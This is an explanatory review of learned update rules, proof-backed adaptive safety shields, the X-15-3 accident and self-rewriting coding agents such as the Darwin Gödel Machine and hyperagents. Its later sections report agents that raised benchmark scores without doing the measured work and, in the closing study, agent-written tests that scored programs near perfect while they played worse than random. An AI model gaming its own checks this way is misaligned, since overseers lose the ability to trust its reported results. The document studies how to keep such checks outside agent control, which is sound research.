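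Other researchers then studied how quickly Lion converges. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) notes that the way Lion was found does not guarantee convergence, and that not knowing the rate was an obstacle in safety-critical or regulated uses. Jiang and Zhang (2025), in *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings*, proved a bound proportional to d^(1/2)T^(−1/4) for d weights and T steps. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many steps, so it is probably of little use for estimating the length of a real training run.

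The same proof also applies to rules that replace Lion's sign function with another suitable function, and it shows which limit or penalty each rule imposes. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Lizhang Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) uses this to show that Muon, a newer optimiser, limits how much each weight matrix can stretch its input.

The theory doesn't explain why Lion trains some networks better than others. Lizhang Chen and colleagues tested Lion alongside related rules and found that Lion worked best on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but the trend reversed on an older image network. They suspect this is because the search that found Lion had scored its candidates on transformers. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that the abrupt sign function can cause convergence problems in some models, and describes a variant that replaces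 it with a smoother function.

Finding H took skill and, by the team's account, some guesswork. Software may make this easier. *Toward a Systematic Understanding and Interactive Search of Lyapunov-Style Proofs in Optimization* (2026) presents a procedure that turns certain existing convergence proofs into Lyapunov proofs, and reports four new ones. A proof assistant could also help with details. Machine-checking the Lion proof would have exposed an error in one worked example, which gives the limit as 1 instead of 1/λ.

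### Rules stored in neural networks

A search can also store the update rule in a neural network trained to output the updates, so the rule is a large set of numbers instead of a formula. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues did this for agents that learn from rewards in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025). In Q-learning, people write the formula for the target, which is the value that each estimate should move towards, whereas in their system, DiscoRL, a network produces the targets for the agent's choices and internal predictions.

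According to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), an online summary, one version of the rule beat earlier hand-designed rules on a set of Atari games and also worked on benchmarks it had not met in training. Oh and colleagues released the code and the numbers for another version, so anyone can run it and trace each update. But the update rule depends on the numbers as well as the code, so reading the code reveals little about what the rule does. The code has no equivalent of line 4 from which to derive where an agent will settle.

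The proof that Lion's weights stay within 1/λ depends only on the form of line 4 and on s being between −1 and 1. The limit would therefore still hold if a neural network computed s, as long as ordinary code clipped the network's output to that range. This would not guarantee convergence, because the output could point in the wrong direction indefinitely.

Researchers can sometimes turn a network back into a formula. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), a network learned one function within a fixed mathematical framework for reinforcement learning. The researchers studied that function and wrote a short formula based on it, which performed as well as the best existing methods in simulated control tasks. But the formula is a new rule, so anything proved about it needn't be true of the network.

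Searching directly for formulas takes a lot of compute in reinforcement learning. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that a single run of Lion's search evaluated about 30,000 functions, even though it started from a good optimiser. For an agent, each evaluation usually requires a compute-intensive simulation, and the study left this kind of search out of its experiments.

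### Update rules written by language models

A program search can use language models to propose whole programs instead of making random edits, which may reduce the number of candidates to test. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to write rules for learning from rewards as executable code, while the agent's network, optimiser and training settings stay fixed. The paper argues that only complete training runs can show how good a rule is, because settings that make one rule stable often fail for another.

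*OPTScientist* (2026) uses several language-model agents to design optimisers for transformers. It argues that unrestricted code search tends to produce invalid programs that are hard to audit, while a narrow search finds only variants of known methods. Its agents therefore write in a small language that makes every stored quantity and operation explicit. This should make a rule easier to analyse, though the analysis must still be done separately.

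It isn't clear that anyone has given a rule written by a language model the kind of proof that Lion received. Informal explanations are more common. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes an evolutionary search that also arrived at sign-based updates. It suggests that the winning rule dropped one of Adam's corrections because the rule starts with small steps, which may have the same effect. The search used training runs of only 500 steps, and the paper says some of the rule's constants need investigation over longer runs. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers for language models, also says discovered rules need especially careful validation across model sizes.

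### An explanation after adoption

The Lyapunov paper appeared in October 2023, eight months after the paper that introduced Lion. By then Google was using Lion in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements. Liu recalls that his group at first did not believe Lion was a correct algorithm and tried hard to find variants with a better theoretical basis. They changed their minds because they could write the rule down and study it. They could do this because Lion is a short program, but the search did not require a short program, and the tests that selected Lion would have accepted an equally successful rule that nobody could explain.

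The limit on the weights takes a few lines to prove, and a search could check every candidate for a property like that before running it. The convergence proof took much longer. Each run of the search tested 20,000 to 30,000 programs in about three days, while people took months to explain one of them. A system that adopted a new update rule after every successful search would soon be running rules that nobody had analysed, even if each was short enough to read.

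## Controllers that learn without losing their safety proof

A shield can keep a moving machine safe while it learns. It checks each action that a learning controller proposes and replaces any action that it can't show to be safe. The controller can then learn by trial and error without anyone having to analyse its network. But a fixed shield has to allow for the worst conditions the machine might meet, which can make the machine very cautious. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that also learn, but only in ways that an existing proof covers.

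### A car as a hybrid program

A safety proof for a moving machine needs a description of both its code and its physics. A hybrid program combines the two, with discrete steps of control code and equations for continuous motion. Feng and colleagues use one for a train that has to stop before a certain point. A version for a car approaching an obstacle repeats two steps:

1. Control: brake fully or, if a condition called the guard holds, accelerate at a rate A.
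2. Motion: for at most T seconds, the gap d to the obstacle shrinks at the rate v, while the speed v rises or falls according to the choice in step 1. The car stops when v reaches 0.

The safety claim is that d never falls below 0, however often the steps repeat and whichever permitted option the controller picks each time. A proof of this claim therefore covers any permitted option a learner picks, before or after more training. Differential dynamic logic is a formal logic for such claims, and the proof assistant KeYmaera X checks proofs in it.

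Suppose that full braking slows the car by at least b. From speed v, the car then stops within v²/(2b). At 20 m/s with b = 4 m/s², this is 50 m. The invariant is that the gap is always at least this long:

d ≥ v²/(2b)

Before the car accelerates, the guard has to ensure that the invariant will still hold T seconds later:

d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the car covers while accelerating, and the last is its stopping distance from the higher speed. With A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, a car at 20 m/s covers 10.25 m while reaching 21 m/s, and may then need 55.1 m to stop. It can therefore accelerate only if the gap is at least 65.4 m.

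A runtime monitor evaluates the guard each time the learner proposes to accelerate. If the gap is 60 m, the monitor rejects the proposal and the shield brakes instead. Designers must also prove that at least one action is permitted wherever the invariant holds, so that the shield always has a fallback, which here is braking.

### One proof for every braking rate

Let c be the car's true braking rate, which nobody knows exactly. The proof needs only that b is above 0 and no higher than c:

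- While the car brakes, the gap shrinks at the rate v. The stopping distance v²/(2b) shrinks at the rate vc/b, which is at least v because c is at least b. The gap therefore stays long enough.
- While the car accelerates, the guard has already reserved enough room.
- When data raise b to a value that is still no higher than c, v²/(2b) gets smaller, so the invariant still holds.

If b rises from 4 to 5 m/s², the gap the car must keep at 20 m/s falls from 50 m to 40 m. The gap it needs before accelerating falls from 65.4 m to 54.4 m, so a car 60 m from the obstacle may now accelerate. The old proof still applies because b appears in it as a symbol.

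The shield can't safely lower b again. If b went from 5 back to 4 while the car was 45 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the car would already be too close. Feng and colleagues therefore allow bounds only to tighten, and they require a proof that tightening a bound never makes a safe state unsafe.

### When the data mislead

An inference rule turns measurements into a new value of b. Suppose each measurement of the braking rate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². The average of n measurements then has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n m/s². To keep the probability of setting b too high to at most one in a million, the rule must subtract 4.75 times this standard deviation from the average. The table shows the result for measurements that average 5.48 m/s².

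| Measurements | Amount subtracted (m/s²) | Result (m/s²) | New value of b (m/s²) | Gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.38 | 3.10 | 4 (unchanged) | 50 m |
| 4 | 1.19 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 46.6 m |
| 25 | 0.48 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 40 m |

Bad luck can still make b too high. If b is 5 but the car really brakes at 4 m/s², a car that keeps a gap of 40 m at 20 m/s will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The shield won't intervene in time because it relies on b.

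The guarantee allows for this possibility through a safety budget ε, the total probability of failure that designers choose to tolerate. Every inference from noisy data uses up part of this budget. Feng and colleagues prove that a system that starts in a safe state with correct bounds stays safe indefinitely with probability at least 1 − ε, if its surroundings fit the model. Once the budget runs out, the bounds stop changing, but the controller can keep learning within them.

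An inference policy decides which measurements to combine and how much of the budget to spend. The system can learn this policy too, because no choice the policy makes can break the guarantee as long as it doesn't see the measured values. If it could take 25 measurements and use only the highest, the risk would be about 25 times the stated risk. The shield also never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle, because the car's later position may depend on what it measured earlier.

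The amount to subtract depends heavily on what designers assume about the noise. If they know only the standard deviation of the errors and not their distribution, they can use Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. With 25 measurements and the same one-in-a-million risk, they would then subtract 100 m/s² instead of 0.48, and b would never change. In one experiment by Feng and colleagues, a shield that used Chebyshev's inequality did no better than one that learned nothing.

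### Results in simulation

Feng and colleagues trained agents on four simulated tasks. In the first, a train repeatedly crosses the same hill. In the second, the track changes from episode to episode, and they ran it with both precise and noisy sensors. In the third, a robot with a lamp has to find a bridge and cross a river at night. In the fourth, an aircraft has to avoid another aircraft. They compared agents with no shield, a fixed shield and an adaptive shield, and gave all three the same kind of estimates about their surroundings. The table gives average scores after training and crashes during training, over three runs.

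| Task | Score, no shield | Score, fixed shield | Score, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, precise sensors | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

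No agent with a shield crashed during training or testing. Agents without a shield crashed during training, and in every setting but one they also crashed afterwards. The adaptive shield recovered most of the performance lost with the fixed shield. The robot with the fixed shield never crossed the river, because the shield's estimate of the bridge's location never became certain enough to allow it.

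In all tasks but the first, the budget was one in ten million per episode. Three runs without a crash can't confirm a failure rate that low, so the evidence for that rate is the proof. Larger budgets led to crashes. With noisy sensors and a budget of 0.1 per episode, the train crashed 124 times on average during training. That is within the guarantee, which allowed about 400 crashes over the 4,000 or more episodes. At 0.001 the average was 0.3 crashes, and with smaller budgets there were none.

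The aircraft task also depends on the assumption that two sources of evidence err independently. The agent can fly more gently if it establishes that the other aircraft follows the rules for avoiding collisions. Radio calls and the other aircraft's path both provide evidence of this, but each wrongly indicates compliance with a probability of one in 10,000, which exceeds the risk budget. If the errors are independent, both sources are wrong only once in 100 million cases, which is within the budget. A single fault that could cause both errors would raise the risk to as much as one in 10,000, a thousand times the budget.

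Using the shields added at most 15 per cent to training time. Designing them takes more expertise. The four tasks produced 32 statements to prove, and KeYmaera X could prove 27 of them with little or no help. An experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

### Changing a model together with its proof

Raising b changes only a number in the model, but sometimes the equations of motion need to change. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, introduced verification-preserving model updates. Each update takes a model and a script that proves it safe, and returns a new model with its own proof script. One update adds an error term to the equations and changes the controller's guards to leave more room. Another replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle, and makes the controller keep clear of the whole circle.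 KeYmaera X can check the new proof, so people don't have to trust the code that wrote it.

These updates take a lot of computation, so designers generally apply them in advance to build a set of candidate models. While the system runs, it removes any model that the observed motion contradicts and takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model.

For example, suppose three models give a car's braking rate as exactly 4, 5 and 6 m/s². At first the car has to keep a gap of 50 m at 20 m/s, which is the stopping distance under the most cautious model. After one second of full braking from that speed, the models predict speeds of 16, 15 and 14 m/s. If the car is going at 15 m/s, only the second model remains, and the required gap at 20 m/s falls to 40 m. Fulton and Platzer also describe a version that prefers actions for which the models predict different results, so that it can eliminate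 wrong models sooner.

The system is provably always safe if the initial set contains an accurate model. No observation contradicts that model, so it stays in the set, and every action the system takes is safe under it. The proof requires accurate measurements, because a single bad reading could eliminate the accurate model. The later method with a safety budget allows for noise.

Fulton and Platzer tested the approach on simulated cruise control, where an unknown factor changed how strongly the car responded to commands. It had no collisions in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for an earlier method, and it also earned more reward. They translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proof did not cover the exact code that ran. Tools for compiling such models with a proof already existed, but they chose Python for convenience.

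### The loss of the X-15-3

In 1967 the X-15-3, a research aircraft whose controller adjusted itself without a safety proof, broke apart in flight. It was one of three X-15 rocket planes, which together made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968, and the only one with the MH-96, a controller that changed its own gains. A gain sets how strongly a controller reacts to the difference between the target rotation and the measured rotation. High gains give a quick response, but gains that are too high make the aircraft oscillate. The MH-96 raised its gains until it detected signs of oscillation, then lowered them.

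The controller worked well on most flights. In 2008 Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, noted that pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with fixed gains. They also reconstructed the last flight, on 15 November 1967, from an earlier account based on radio communications:

1. At about 26 km, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded control, and the pilot, Major Michael Adams, switched to backup systems.
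2. A planned rocking of the wings went too far, and the aircraft began to drift off its heading.
3. At its peak of about 81 km, it pointed 15 degrees to the right of its path. It then turned further and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound.
4. At about 36 km, Adams recovered from the spin, but the aircraft was upside down and diving.
5. The MH-96 began a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation that prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke apart at about 20 km.

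According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the control system contributed to the accident, but the initiating event was essentially an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment. Human factors may also have contributed. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* suggests that Adams may have played down the severity of his vertigo. The accident board recommended screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo and giving the control room a display of the aircraft's heading. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, a NASA review by Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), examined how people and automated systems interacted to produce the loss. An Edwards Air Force Base photo caption, *X-15 in flight*, cites a NASA report that attributes the crash to the adaptive controller alone, omitting the electrical anomaly and any human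 factors.

Dydek and colleagues tested the controller's role in a simulation that modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right wing's control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its path near the peak and entered a spin, and its controller began a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings or the pilot's recovery from the spin. The result supports the view that a sudden loss of control could take the aircraft beyond what the MH-96 could handle, but the 80 per cent figure was an assumption.

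Dydek and colleagues then designed a new adaptive controller, which completed the manoeuvre despite the same simulated failure. Its equations include an unknown loss of control effectiveness and the limits on how far each surface can move. The limits matter because once a surface reaches them, stronger commands have no effect, and a controller that kept learning from the remaining error could raise its commands indefinitely. The new controller subtracts the part of the error caused by the limits and learns only from the rest, which lets them guarantee stability despite the limits.

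They conclude that with modern controllers every X-15 flight would have ended safely. That claim goes well beyond what a simulation of one failure can support, especially since they knew which failure to include in the equations, while the MH-96's designers had to prepare for failures that hadn't happened yet.

### Conditions outside the model

Someone who writes a safety proof today has the same problem. The guarantee from Feng and colleagues applies only if the machine always moves as the equations allow and the measurement errors follow the stated distribution. Suppose the car learns on a dry road that it can brake at 5 m/s², then reaches ice, where it can manage only 2 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs 100 m to stop, but the shield requires only 40 m. The inference from the dry road was correct, and the safety budget doesn't cover this error because the model assumed a constant braking rate.

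Designers can widen the model to allow for changing conditions. For trains on unknown slopes, Feng and colleagues let the slope's effect vary along the track, but limit how much it can change per metre. A measurement therefore becomes less informative about the track ahead as the train moves away from where it was made. The same approach would work for a road that gradually becomes more slippery, but a sudden patch of ice would break the limit. To cover that case, the model would have to allow for a braking rate as low as 2 m/s² anywhere ahead. A car travelling at 20 m/s would then have to leave 100 m for braking even on a dry road, unless it could detect ice in advance.

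A monitor can sometimes detect that the model is wrong, but this may not help. Fulton and Platzer's published algorithm allows an action if every remaining model permits it. If the car's true braking rate is 4.5 m/s² and the candidate models use 4, 5 and 6, the first accurate measurement eliminates all three. With no models left, every action meets this condition, so the shield blocks nothing. Designers could make the car brake whenever this happens, but without a valid model they couldn't prove that it would stop in time.

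## Self-rewriting agents that test instead of prove

A safety proof for a car can use equations of motion, but nobody has such equations for a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and run code. The effect of a change to the agent's code depends on how the model responds to it, and a testing tool that helps in one setup may hinder the agent in another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a test. Its system, the DGM, rewrites its own code and measures each new version on programming tasks.

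### One cycle of the DGM

The language model's weights never change. The DGM edits only the harness around the model, which is a Python repository. The first agent had just two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each cycle then goes as follows:

1. The DGM picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A fixed prompt has the language model study the parent's code and benchmark logs and propose one new feature.
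3. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task and implements it in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a set of benchmark tasks.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, the archive stores it along with its score. Otherwise the DGM discards it.

A child can enter the archive with a lower score than its parent. The acceptance gate in step 5 preserves only the ability to edit code, because an agent without it could have no children. Scores matter in step 1, where the DGM favours agents that perform well and have few children. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a follow-up to the DGM, give a formula for a similar rule:

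weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here a is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and n is the number of working children the agent already has. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probability of selection. Suppose the first agent scored 0.4 and had one child, which scored 0.5 and had two children of its own. The archive then holds four agents, and m is 0.4:

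| Score | Working children | Weight | Probability of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.24 | 28% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 | 28% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.27 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 | 14% |

The best agent is less likely to be the next parent than an agent that scored 0.3 but has not yet been used as a parent. This helps when a useful change lowers the score at first. In the DGM's run on one benchmark, the line of agents that led to the final winner twice scored below the previous parent, at cycles 4 and 56, before beating every earlier agent.

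### What 80 cycles achieved

Zhang, Hu and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tasks require changes to Python repositories, which may involve several files. Polyglot tasks cover several programming languages and mostly involve writing a solution in a single file. Full benchmark runs are expensive, so each child first attempted 10 tasks and attempted 50 more only if it did well enough. On SWE-bench, the strongest agents then attempted another 140.

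After 80 cycles, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. For Polyglot, the share rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The full benchmark gives the better estimate, because an agent chosen for its score on a few tasks may have been partly lucky. The SWE-bench figures come from the tasks used in the search, so they could be too high for the same reason.

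Trials on other tasks and models suggest that much of the gain was real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot, twice as much as the initial agent, although the search had never used Polyglot. The best agent from the Polyglot run solved 24.5 per cent of SWE-bench, compared with 20 per cent for the initial agent. The SWE-bench agent had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced that model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved harness solved 59.5 per cent of tasks and the original harness 19 per cent. With o3-mini, the evolved harness solved 33 per cent and the original 23 per cent.

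Most of the successful edits were ones a human engineer might have tried. The DGM learned to view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to replace a particular string. It also started making several attempts at a task and using another model call to pick the best one. Its final SWE-bench agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but worse than the best closed-source agents.

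Several attempts at each task also use more computation than one, which may explain part of the gain. *Dalek* (2026), which presents a different agent design, cites a study that compared automatically evolved harnesses with simply using more computation on each task, giving both approaches the same feedback and computing budget. The evolved harnesses did not consistently do better, and their gains carried over only weakly to new tasks.

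Zhang, Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the DGM to see what each contributed. In one version, the initial agent made every edit, and scores rose early on but soon levelled off. Another version had no archive and always built on the latest working agent, so one bad edit made later progress harder. The complete DGM did better than both versions on both benchmarks. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and incurred language-model charges that the researchers describe as significant.

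### A score in place of a theorem

The Gödel machine's target theorem covers the machine's whole future, including later rewrites. A benchmark score shows only that one version, with one language model, solved some share of a particular set of tasks. It doesn't guarantee anything about other tasks or about properties the tests don't measure, such as whether the agent's new code has security holes. Some versions raised their score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

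A test also has advantages over a proof. It runs the actual program with the actual language model, so nobody has to describe either in axioms that might be false. It can also detect improvements that nobody knows how to prove, which probably include nearly all useful changes to a harness like this one.

A high score doesn't directly show that an agent will produce good descendants. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that it will, because editing an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should get better at editing itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) question whether scores predict which agents are worth modifying. For example, suppose agent X solves 40 per cent of tasks but its descendants get stuck at 35 per cent, while agent Y solves 30 per cent and has descendants that reach 45 per cent. Someone choosing by score would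 pick X, and would learn that Y has better descendants only by modifying both.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues instead rate an agent by how well its descendants perform. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), they prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing this rating exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. This recovers some of what the theorem offered, because the rating includes the value of later rewrites. But a real system has to estimate the rating, since most descendants don't exist yet.

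### Hyperagents, which can edit the editor

In the DGM, step 2 always uses the same prompt, which people wrote for coding agents. This is a problem for other kinds of task. Getting better at writing poetry doesn't make an agent better at changing its own code, and a prompt about coding tools won't help it much either.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, from Meta and several universities, made this step editable too. Their program, called a hyperagent, combines a task agent, which does the task, with a meta agent, which rewrites code. The meta agent can change any part of the program, including itself. Its first instruction was only "Modify any part of the codebase at", followed by the location of the code. It also had access to earlier test results and the number of cycles remaining. In the notation B(t+1) = L(B(t), E(t)), the code that proposes changes is now part of B instead of a fixed L.

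On the full Polyglot benchmark, the share of tasks solved rose from 0.084 to 0.267, about the same gain as the DGM's. The difference was larger in two other domains. In paper review, agents predicted whether a machine learning conference had accepted a paper. In reward design, they wrote the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot while it learns to move. The table gives median scores over five runs on test tasks that the search had not used. The last row gives scores for a fixed solution designed by people.

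| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with its prompt adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates what the agents learned. The initial agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the early gain came from fixing the format. Notes saved by one of the hyperagents imply that about half of the papers in that run had been accepted, in which case guessing would score about 0.5. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the final score is 0.590 to 0.750, which includes the human-designed reviewer's 0.630.

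For the robot, the agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, but the test asked for rewards that make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The standard reward is the height itself, which teaches the robot to stand tall. The evolved agents almost always wrote rewards that taught it to jump, which gets it higher. The confidence interval for their score is 0.355 to 0.436, and its lower end is slightly above the standard reward's score of 0.348.

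The full hyperagents did not score significantly better than the DGM whose prompt had been adapted by hand, so their clearest benefit here is that nobody had to write a new prompt for each domain. A run of 100 cycles in these two domains used roughly 84 million tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process), including 33 million for rewriting code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the language model, the tasks, the scoring and the number of cycles fixed. They also fixed the rule for choosing parents, except in a preliminary experiment where agents could edit it. They did this for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation and to keep runs comparable. The agents' code ran in isolated containers, and the researchers published a log of every change, so people can read each edit afterwards. But people can't tell from the code alone how the language model will behave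 with it. The researchers also warn that more capable systems of this kind could change much faster than people can audit them.

### Testing the meta agent on its own

A better final agent doesn't prove that the meta agent improved. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with two agents, A and B, that both score zero. Any meta agent can raise A's score by 0.1 or B's by 0.8. If an early meta agent works on A and a later one on B, the later one appears far better, even though the two meta agents are equally good.

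To separate the two effects, Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend what they call a swap test, which gives an earlier and a later meta agent the same starting agent and the same budget, then compares the agents they produce. In their review of published work, only four of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure made this comparison. The DGM's trial with a fixed editor shows that letting the editor change helps over a whole run, but it is not a swap test, because the two runs soon have different agents to work on.

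Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment on hyperagents that comes close to a swap test. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards, and transferred the task agent, the meta agent, both or neither to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They used the initial version of any agent they didn't transfer. In each trial, a fixed meta agent had 50 cycles to improve a task agent. The measure, imp@50, is the test score of the best resulting agent, chosen on separate validation tasks, minus the starting agent's score.

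| Evolved part | Gain in each of five runs | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The first and third rows start from the same task agent and differ only in the meta agent. The evolved meta agent did far better in every run, on a type of task new to it. This is good evidence that the code for making improvements had improved. By contrast, agents transferred from the hand-adapted DGM had a median gain of zero.

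The evolved meta agents had acquired code for tracking scores across generations and a memory for storing their conclusions. One set of notes recorded that generation 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers but rejected too many, while generation 64 was more balanced but slightly less accurate. The notes also recorded that a later correction had gone too far, causing the agent to accept 94 per cent of papers, and contained a plan for stricter rules in the next version.

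The comparison has two weaknesses. Each meta agent had the same number of cycles, but the evolved ones may have made more calls to the language model in each cycle. The initial meta agent was also easy to beat. It began with a task agent that scored zero because it couldn't produce answers in the right format, and in three of five runs the gain was 0.00.

The head start also mattered less over a longer run in which meta agents could keep rewriting themselves. After 200 cycles, runs that began with an evolved hyperagent reached a median score of 0.64, and those that began with the initial one reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Showing that improvement compounds would take several swap tests in a row, with larger gains each time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

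An evolved meta agent also improved ProofAutoGrader, the benchmark's own grading program, which was designed by people. It raised the share of grades that matched those of human experts from 0.561 to 0.601.

### Meta^n and the number of levels

Kim, Lee, Jwa and Kang proposed a different approach, Meta^n, in August 2026. According to Envisioning's *Meta^n (Recursive Self-Improvement through Emergent Depth)* (2026), an online summary, they argue that self-editing systems have to leave part of their editing machinery untouched to stay stable, which limits them to about two levels in practice.

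Meta^n has a fixed operation, Ω, that adds one layer of code at a time. With S(k) for a stack of k layers,

S(k+1) = S(k) + Ω(S(k), traces of S(k))

where the traces are records of how the stack ran, and the plus sign means putting a new layer on top. Ω reads the code and the traces, and writes a new layer that prepares a strategy and a library of functions for the layers below. Suppose, for instance, that a program for visual puzzles keeps failing when a shape has been rotated. The next layer might check for rotation first and supply a function that turns the shape back. The process stops when another layer no longer improves the score on validation tasks. Meta^n also keeps an archive, which it uses to search through different chains of layers.

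On ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark designed to resist memorised skills, Meta^n scored above zero, while two earlier systems, OpenEvolve and Gödel Agent, scored zero. Tests with parts of Meta^n removed showed that most of the benefit of adding layers came from what each layer passes on to the next.

Hyperagents fit the first half of the argument, because their scoring, their tasks and usually their choice of parents stay fixed. Whether they are limited to two levels depends on what counts as a level. A hyperagent has only a task agent and a meta agent, but the meta agent can rewrite itself, and the new version carries out the next rewrite. The improvement procedure can therefore change repeatedly without a third level, and the fixed parts don't limit how many times this happens.

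The limit could still hold for what such systems have achieved so far. The experiment with olympiad problems compares an evolved meta agent with the initial one, so it shows that the editor improved once, but not that it keeps improving over successive versions. The claim seems too strong about what the code allows, and nobody has properly tested whether it holds for actual results.

Meta^n also keeps a fixed part, Ω, which is an update rule that the system can never change. In that respect, Meta^n modifies less of itself than a hyperagent does. One advantage is that people have a single procedure to analyse. A fixed rule can still destabilise a system, although Envisioning claims that Ω can't because it never changes. The rule that raised the step size after every success never changed, yet it made learning diverge. Meta^n's protection comes from the validation scores, which determine when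 it stops adding layers.

### Replications and later systems

It seems that no one has independently replicated the DGM or hyperagents yet. The hyperagents study included new runs of the DGM, but Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune worked on both projects. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) provides code and a protocol for a smaller experiment, but reports no completed run with a language model.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. They found that only 22 per cent evaluated two or more reruns of the full process, and 60 per cent tested the result on tasks that were not used to select it. The hyperagents study did both for paper review and robot rewards, so its results in those two areas are more convincing than most.

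Several later systems also make the improvement procedure editable. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that rewrite both their written task skills and the procedure for improving those skills. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) extends the idea to training data and model weights as well as the harness. Its meta agent rewrites how the other parts diagnose failures and propose changes, though a human expert can take over that role. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Wen describes in a July 2026 survey, also lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents they judge.

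## Keeping the check outside the code that can be rewritten

An agent that can rewrite its own code can often rewrite the tests for that code too. This helps because people can't write new tests after every edit, but it also means an edit can pass because the tests got easier. In 2026, researchers tried several ways to keep the acceptance check outside the agent's control, including a hidden test, a proof checker in a part of the system that never changes, and a contract around each call to a language model.

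### Agents that write their own tests

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model read its current program, its tests and their results, then submitted new versions of the program and tests. The tests produced a self-score between 0 and 1. The researchers also measured how well each final program played in 30 complete games that the model never saw. These games ran under altered conditions. For example, the game sometimes repeated the program's previous action instead of taking the new one.

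Without protection, each new version replaced the old one. Seven models each played five games, producing 35 final programs. All 35 had self-scores of at least 0.70, but 15 played worse than a program that chose actions at random. On Pong, GPT-5.5's final program had a self-score of 1.00 and a game score of −21, the lowest possible.

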